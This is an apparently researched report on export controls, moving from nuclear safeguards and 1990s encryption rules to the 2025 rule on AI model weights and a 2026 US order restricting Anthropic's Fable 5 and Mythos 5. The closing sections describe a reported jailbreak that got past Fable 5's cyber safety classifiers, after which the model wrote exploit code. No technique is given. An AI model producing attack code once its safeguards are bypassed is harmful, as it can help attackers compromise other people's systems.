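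Bhabha also objected that safeguards would pass from one generation of material to the next. If the agency supplied fuel, it could inspect the plutonium made from that fuel, then whatever a second reactor made from the plutonium, and so on. A country that accepted help once, to get started, might never be free of inspectors. The draft also let the agency require countries to hand over plutonium they did not need, which Bhabha said would let the agency's board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate them.

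The Americans replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so national stocks of it would mostly be material available for bombs. This was a strong technical point, but it did not answer Bhabha's complaint about who would decide. The board gave lasting seats to the countries most advanced in atomic energy, although India had devised the formula for allocating those seats and had obtained one for itself.

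France and Switzerland eventually found a compromise. A country could keep as much plutonium as it needed for research or for reactors it already had or was building, under continuing inspection. It would deposit the rest with the agency, which had to return it promptly when the country had a use for it. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. Thailand, probably at American prompting, added a clause that allowed any country to request safeguards on its own activities. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although some delegates had thought no sane government would make such a request.

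The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich sees these negotiations as a conflict between rich and poor countries even more than between East and West. According to VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace*, a summary of a talk she gave in Vienna, many newly independent countries thought safeguards resembled the paternalism of the empires they had just left.

For several years the agency had little to inspect. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, it hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Until then, nuclear supplies moved under American or Euratom safeguards, or under none. Members still disagree about how the agency should balance safeguards and technical help. In July 2026 Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna complained that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards, while technical help depends on additional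 contributions. Iran has its own reasons to want fewer inspections, but developing countries made similar complaints in 1956.

### CIRUS: a promise without inspection

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor as development aid. The United States sold India the heavy water that the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. India promised both countries to use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes. Neither country secured a right to inspect, and the IAEA did not yet exist. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960.

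Canada and the United States had little leverage over India once the CIRUS reactor was running. India had its own natural uranium and learned to make the fuel elements, so nobody abroad could shut the reactor down by withholding fuel. It also built a plant near Bombay, opened in 1964, to extract plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS.

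Two IAEA inspectors were visiting India on the day of the test. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, recounts that one of them, Dimitri Perricos, noticed people smirking at his hotel and learned why from the newspapers' front pages. The inspectors could not have prevented the test or warned of it because the agency had no right to inspect CIRUS.

India said that it had kept its promise, because its 1974 test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim was less strange then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation, and the agreement with Canada did not define "peaceful". But the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had written to Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would regard any such explosion as a breach. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation after the test and ended it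 in 1976. This slowed India's power programme, which relied on Canadian designs, but India kept the CIRUS reactor and ran it until 2010.

The test also led the main exporting countries to begin meeting in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions, so that a buyer refused by one could not simply go to another.

### Tarapur: control through the fuel

The United States had a much stronger hold over the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay. America's General Electric built its two reactors, which began supplying electricity in 1969. They ran on enriched uranium, which India could not make. In a 1963 agreement, India promised to buy all of Tarapur's fuel from the United States for thirty years, and the United States promised to sell it. India also accepted inspections at Tarapur and could reprocess the used fuel only if both governments determined that safeguards would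 remain effective.

After India's 1974 test, Congress tightened the conditions for every customer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 allowed fuel exports to countries without recognised nuclear weapons only if they put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, including those they had built themselves. Existing customers had about two years to comply. India refused, pointing out that the 1963 agreement contained no such term and that it had kept to the conditions at Tarapur.

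In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two fuel shipments to India. President Jimmy Carter overruled it, partly because he feared that a refusal would free India from its own obligations. The House voted to block him, but the Senate supported him by 48 to 46 and the shipments went ahead. The dispute continued until 1982, when President Ronald Reagan and Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with the safeguards still in place. China and Russia later supplied fuel too.

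Defenders of the 1978 law could argue that a country which had exploded a device made with foreign help had no claim to more of it, and that one Congress cannot bind the next. India could reply that it had built a power station relying on a promise, and that the United States had changed the terms on its own. Both arguments are reasonable, so a long contract with a foreign government gives a buyer less security than it appears to.

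The American threat was also weaker than it looked, because India held a large stock of used American fuel containing plutonium and might consider itself free to reprocess it if the United States stopped supplying Tarapur. The United States therefore had to ensure that Tarapur received fuel, if only from France, to keep its conditions in force. India had already chosen natural-uranium reactors for most of its later power stations, partly to avoid depending on foreign enriched fuel, and the dispute gave it little reason to reconsider.

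### Does civilian aid spread weapons?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a general pattern behind cases like India's in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He compiled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military disputes, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially when they also faced a security threat. He argued that civilian aid trains people and provides equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to leaders who come to want one.

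Fuhrmann reports that about 80 per cent of the countries that started weapons programmes had received civilian aid first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before such aid was generally available. The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence against civilian aid than it seems, because so many countries had signed aid agreements by the 1960s that almost any country able to attempt a bomb would have been among them, and most recipients never attempted one. The regression results are better evidence, but they are based on the number of agreements, some of which led to few deliveries. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to sign many agreements.

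Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined "sensitive" nuclear transfers between 1951 and 2000, defined as those involving weapon design, significant amounts of weapon-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Countries that received such help were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig argues that these transfers are much more dangerous than ordinary reactors and training. China received sensitive help from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from China, and all three built nuclear weapons. Japan built a reprocessing plant with French help and Brazil received German enrichment technology, but neither has built a nuclear weapon.

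In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller compared countries that had or were building power reactors with other countries, and found that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is overstated. He accepts that a power programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb. But he argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier for outsiders to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because the country usually depends on foreign fuel and parts.

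These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the three researchers measured different things. A country can sign nuclear agreements without building a power station, and it can build power stations without receiving an enrichment plant. India's first nuclear device fits Fuhrmann's account best, because India made it with a donated research reactor and a reprocessing plant it had largely built itself. The Tarapur power station fits Miller's, because India's need for fuel kept inspectors there. However, only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so classifying a few cases differently can change an estimate considerably. The evidence is strongest against exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, and much weaker against exporting power reactors whose owners must keep buying fuel.

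### Article IV

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, turned conditional supply into a general bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Suppliers agree not to export nuclear material to them without safeguards. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

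Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", so long as they keep their promises about weapons. It also commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The treaty gave other countries, at least on paper, a claim to what Eisenhower had offered as American generosity.

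Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a supplier to sell any particular item, and it mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Iran argues that the right to peaceful use includes enriching its own uranium, while the United States has long denied that the treaty creates a specific right to enrich. Suppliers have usually acted on the narrower reading and refused to sell enrichment plants even to treaty members in good standing. Modern Diplomacy's *Inspectors for Peace* (2024) quotes Roehrlich on the frustration this unequal system has caused among countries without nuclear weapons.

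India called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and never signed it, so it has no rights under Article IV. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, agreed to let its members sell nuclear technology to India for civilian use anyway.

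## Controls on software, from encryption in the 1990s to AI model weights in 2025

Nuclear suppliers had a lasting hold over some customers because reactors need fuel. Software suppliers have much less hold, since a customer with a copy of a program can run it indefinitely and pass on more copies at almost no cost. The United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and in January 2025 it placed controls on the weights of the largest closed AI models. It dropped most of the encryption controls in January 2000, after years of evasion and complaint, and repealed the control on weights in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

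### Encryption on the arms list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States put it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms. By the early 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary people wanted it too, but a company that built strong encryption into an office program still had to apply for an arms-export licence to sell the program abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) advised on the applications, and strong encryption in foreign hands made it harder for the agency to intercept foreign communications.

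Officials judged the strength of an encryption program by the length of its keys. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an attacker can always try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. No computer could search through all the 128-bit keys. From 1992, programs with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick export approval, but companies could rarely export stronger ones except for banks and a few other favoured users. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to everyone else.

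Computers soon became fast enough to break encryption within the limit. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours on a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

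Lotus tried a compromise in 1996 with the export version of its office program, Notes. It used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits in a form that only the agency could read. The NSA therefore had to find only the remaining 40 bits, while any other eavesdropper had to find all 64. In 1997, a newspaper alarmed Swedish politicians by reporting that their parliament and tax authority were using the program.

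### Published programs and the right to publish

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away a program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) that let anyone with a personal computer strongly encrypt email. Others posted it on the internet, and copies reached foreign countries almost immediately. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, although a conviction would not have retrieved any of the copies. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

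The US government treated print more leniently than electronic files. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs but needed a licence to export a disk with the same code. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this rule by taking the source code of a new version to Europe as printed books, scanning some 6,000 pages and legally rebuilding the program there.

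Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that programmers exchange ideas in source code, so requiring permission to publish it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. In September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before that panel could hear it.

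Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on the web for his course. The government told him he could export the printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence for the programs in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code is mainly a device for getting something done. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export controls were lawful.

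### Why the encryption controls gave way

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a means for the authorities to recover keys. Clinton's order also declared that exports could harm national security even where foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, so exporters could no longer win a licence by proving foreign availability. The number of foreign encryption products continued to grow after the order.

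In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University reported in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* that they had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the team judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. The number of products is poor evidence of sales, and few of the companies making them could rival Netscape or Microsoft. But the count made it hard for officials to argue that the controls kept strong encryption from foreign governments or criminals who looked for it.

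The rules of January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. They kept the ban on exports to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. People could post encryption source code on the internet without a review if they told the government where it was.

Commercial pressure did the most to end the controls on encryption. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, online shopping needed stronger protection than 40-bit encryption, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. PGP had already shown that no government could recall a published program, but the controls lasted more than eight years after PGP's release, so leakage alone was not enough to end them. The courts had a narrower influence. The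 White House announced its change of policy four months after Bernstein's court victory, and officials had good reason to lift the controls on published source code before a higher court considered the question.

The controls probably did give the NSA several years in which most foreign users of American software had weak encryption by default. Outsiders can't measure how valuable that was. The controls also harmed Americans, in some cases long afterward. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many current web browsers into accepting the short keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed the export option.

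### The entry for model weights

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture, the design of its calculations, but can't easily reproduce its weights, which require a long computation on a large cluster of chips. A thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere at once. The bureau therefore controlled both the chips and the weights. It also hoped that a slower spread would give developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and work on remedies.

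BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain AI models to any country. It added these weights to the Commerce Control List under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is roughly one step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The firm put this threshold at about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model was affected.

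BIS used the number of operations much as its predecessors had used key length, as a figure officials can check in place of something they can't easily measure. Both figures become less useful as proxies over time. Faster computers made 40-bit encryption less secure, so products within the limit became less attractive to customers. AI developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable and the control covers less of what worried the government.

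The rule had two exemptions that the encryption rules lacked for most of the 1990s. The first was for open-weight models. Anyone could publish a model's weights, whatever its size, and anyone could then export them. A closed model built on an open one was also exempt unless, according to Perkins Coie, the developer's added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

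BIS presented the exemption for open weights as its general practice. The exemption also spared the bureau another case like Bernstein's. His argument that source code is speech would have been harder to make for weights, because people don't read billions of learned numbers to understand each other's ideas, as programmers do with source code.

The second exemption covered closed models that had fallen behind open ones. Entry 4E091 did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". This was a foreign-availability test whose threshold adjusted as more advanced models were published, although American open models counted as much as foreign ones. Clinton's 1996 order had set aside the question of foreign availability.

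### A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to send the weights to a company in Lisbon. The export regulations cover the weights because they are of American origin and unpublished. The training exceeds 10^26 operations, so the weights fall under 4E091 unless the second exemption applies. If a developer could match the best open model of the day with 6 × 10^25 operations, the exemption does not apply, because the closed model took more than that, and the American company needs a licence.

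Only one licence exception was available for weights. Recipients could obtain them without a licence if they or their parent company had headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. They also had to store the weights securely, with measures that included devices no other organisation used, limits on how fast data could leave any system with access to the weights, and server rooms without windows.

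Portugal is not among the 18, so the Lisbon company needs a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. A company from Madrid could receive the same weights without applying for one, and could even keep them in a secure data centre in Lisbon.

Now another developer publishes a stronger open model, which would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. Training the closed model took fewer operations, so 4E091 no longer covers its weights, even though the model hasn't changed. The Lisbon company can now receive them without a licence under that entry.

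The result is different if the stronger open model is better because it was trained more efficiently, and a developer could match it with 8 × 10^25 operations. The closed model took more than that, so the exemption, read literally, does not apply, and the company needs a licence to export weights that are worse than those anyone can download. BIS probably meant to exempt every closed model weaker than the best open one, which is how Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg read the rule, but the text compares training operations. A company in doubt could ask BIS to classify its model, but the rule did not name the benchmarks.

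### The country groups, and weights trained abroad

The rule divided the world into three groups. The first was the United States and its 18 partners. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these places had measures to stop advanced technology from being passed on, and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. The second group was everywhere else except Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, which made up the third.

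The middle group of countries had real advantages over the last group for chips, including national quotas within which BIS would approve sales by default, but very few for weights. By default, BIS would refuse weights to a Portuguese company just as it would to a Chinese one, although a company from the first group could store weights in Portugal but not in China. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, so the rule also divided a market that is meant to have no internal borders.

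The rule put no new restrictions on API access, so the Portuguese hospital could have kept its service. 4E091 also did not require a licence for permanent employees of companies from the first group, so a foreign engineer permanently employed by an American developer could work with the weights.

However they were worded, encryption controls could not stop a competent programmer in Finland or Israel from writing a good encryption program, because the work required nothing American. Training a model with 10^26 operations, by contrast, takes a very large number of advanced chips, and most of the suitable ones come under American export law, so the rule could reach weights trained abroad. BIS treated a foreign data centre full of such chips as a plant and the weights trained there as the plant's product, subject to the same licence as American weights. The weights remained controlled even after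 further training or compression abroad. BIS also told cloud companies to be wary of customers from outside the first group who rented chips to train such a model, because the customer might then take the weights home.

This gave Washington leverage over foreign suppliers that it never had with encryption, but that leverage depended on the United States keeping its lead in chips. The control also didn't cover published weights, so a foreign developer could have released its weights to the whole world without a license. How much 4E091 could protect therefore depended on how far open models trailed closed ones.

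### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No company had to obtain a licence under 4E091, so there is no evidence of whether the requirement would have stopped or delayed a transfer.

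Until BIS repealed 4E091 eighteen months later, an exporter who ignored it was relying on officials not to enforce it, and they could change their minds. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), parts of the rule also restated earlier BIS guidance, and nobody could be sure whether those parts still applied.

BIS abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The interim rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November 2026 and applied from that day. The provision on weights trained abroad depended on 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture chips.

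### From weights back to chips

The new rule mainly covers foreign data centres that let Chinese companies use American chips remotely. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre abroad that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, or about 760 high-end chips at the conversion Perkins Coie used in 2025.

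The operator of the data centre is responsible too, even if another company imported the chips. If an operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, the new rule treats the rental as a transfer that requires a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not exempt data centres that American companies run abroad. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social-media users, provided the exporter reports it. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one.

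The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. It departs from BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing, and BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill on remote access, which has not become law. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS has a stronger case for attaching a condition to chips that have not yet left the United States than for regulating data centres that already have their chips. Those data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving the customers in question, but the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would exempt them from.

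BIS (2026) announced the measure as a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", which are the same advanced hardware it was already controlling. BIS now uses "super intelligence" where others write "AI", although writers on AI usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

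Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. The encryption controls support this view, and BIS's return to hardware is at least consistent with it. But BIS abandoned the control on weights before anyone had tried to evade it, so that control is not a second failure of the same kind.

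No published control specifically on model weights remains in force. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the export regulations, like other American technology, including the rules on forbidden users and uses. The new chip rule may also indirectly affect access to models. WilmerHale reads it as requiring exporters to consider whether a data centre's permitted customers are training models for Chinese companies or providing models to them.

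BIS can still send is-informed letters, and the November rule adds a new provision for them. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went out while 4E091 was not being enforced, and the government lifted the letter's restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

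## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before it could let any foreigner use its two newest AI models. It withdrew them from all customers instead. After two weeks the department let selected American institutions use one of the models again, and four days later it lifted the licence requirement entirely. A customer had sued but dropped the case before a judge ruled, so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was lawful.

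### From an invitation to an order

On 2 June President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show their most advanced models to the government before releasing them. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order also set an August deadline for federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The scheme was voluntary, so developers could still release models without approval.

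Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block sensitive requests about computer security, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started two months earlier with a preview version of Mythos, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

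At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick set out how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

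Anthropic shut both models down that evening. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He wrote in a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the model last answered at 9:57 pm and was unavailable by 9:59, less than five hours after the letter arrived. He received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

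### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The letter covered every destination outside the United States, so even an American using Fable 5 from Lisbon would have needed a licence. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because inside the country the letter also covered foreigners such as a Portuguese doctor working in Boston on a temporary visa, but not citizens or permanent residents. A name, an email address and a payment card do not establish a user's citizenship or immigration status.

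Business customers were even harder to sort. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had built Anthropic's models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Anthropic might know which company had sent a request but not which employee had prompted it. Some of these tools switch to the latest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also warned customers that they might be making deemed exports themselves if their foreign staff used the models, even indirectly.

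The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic faced penalties for any foreigner it let through. With more time, the company might have asked its business customers to vouch for their users and kept a service running for some Americans. Although the order formally applied only to foreigners, it stopped a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to, by the company's count.

### The reported bypass

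Most of the government's reasons came from outside the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get round Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the export control was a last resort. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

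Anthropic described the same discovery as minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. According to the company, the flaws that Fable 5 had found in other people's software were simple and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

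Anthropic published a longer account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. It identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic said it had since given the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and at least eight models could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

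If Anthropic's test is right, the order did not deny a foreign attacker any ability shown in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, offered the same help. Officials were presumably worried about what a better technique might have got out of Fable 5, which the test did not measure.

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on how its filters work. The filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless or routine material. It says Amazon's researchers got into this safety margin and no further. A "universal" jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic says that no tester, including the US government, had found one for Fable 5, despite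 thousands of hours of attempts before the launch.

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Fable 5 then found flaws in software. There is only each side's word for how much this mattered. Sacks's phrase describes something grave, but Lutnick gave no evidence for it in his letter. Anthropic's comparisons come from its own tests, and the company had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. Sacks says that Anthropic refused to act before the letter was sent, while the company's statement of 12 June does not mention any request to fix or withdraw the model.

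Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure apparently led its Secretary to impose a worldwide control. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so the two judgements are compatible. The testers' opinion is public only through Anthropic.

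One of Anthropic's complaints was that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. Independent testing supports this. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and the Congressional Research Service cites that result in its report on the dispute, according to MeriTalk. If no leading model can meet a standard, officials can use it to stop whichever model they choose.

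Officials may also have worried about who was using Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that the government objected to some of the organisations using the model because of their links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export control suits that concern better than it suits the bypass, because it restricts who receives the technology. American criminals at home could also exploit a flaw in Fable 5's filters, and an export control does not apply to them.

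The order also came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. In August a judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but that ruling concerned a different department and law from the June order.

### Which model came back, and to whom

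Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time".

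Officials had approved whole organisations for the list, so Anthropic did not have to check each employee's nationality. The list also meant that the version with fewer safeguards returned first, while the more heavily guarded Fable 5 stayed off. This makes sense if knowing who the users are gives more protection than filtering what they ask. An anonymous customer can get past a filter, but officials can trace misuse by a known organisation, such as a power company.

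On 30 June the department lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

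Reports differ on whether Mythos 5 was back worldwide too. MeriTalk reported early on that the decision restored global access to both models. According to Anthropic's more exact post, the export controls on both had ended, but only "a set of US organizations" had Mythos 5 again, under the approval of 26 June. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. A line added on 1 July says that access to both models "is now restored" but does not specify for whom.

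Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public, so there was no worldwide service to restore. At the beginning of July the Commerce Department no longer required a licence for it, but in practice access was still limited to approved American institutions. This limit, which excluded foreign partners, apparently rested on an understanding between Anthropic and the government that had no published text and no appeal procedure.

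### The two laws cited in the letter

Lutnick's letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, considers it new to use either provision against an AI model.

Section 4817 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a broad order because it bases controls on the technology, regardless of the buyer. But it also has procedural requirements. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that, as they read it, section 4817 requires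 before officials identify an emerging technology for control. The department could argue that interim controls are meant to take effect before a long procedure is complete. But if that argument has no limit, an order that applies "until further notice" could last indefinitely.

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This power fits the speed of the order but not its scope, because the letter also covered Canadians and Portuguese. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

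BIS's earlier "is informed" letters on chips for China were narrower than the June 2026 order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they concerned particular customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, and were often a first step towards public restrictions.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for turning that worry into a licence requirement for every foreigner. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto under a false name. The same is true of every online service, so this reasoning would let BIS extend a rule about a few countries to all countries whenever a company cannot verify its customers.

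### Whether a model is "technology"

Export law defines technology as information necessary, or "required" in the regulations' wording, for developing, producing or using some other item. The drawings of a missile engine are technology because an engineer needs them to build the engine. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not name any item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it can hardly have meant systems like these.

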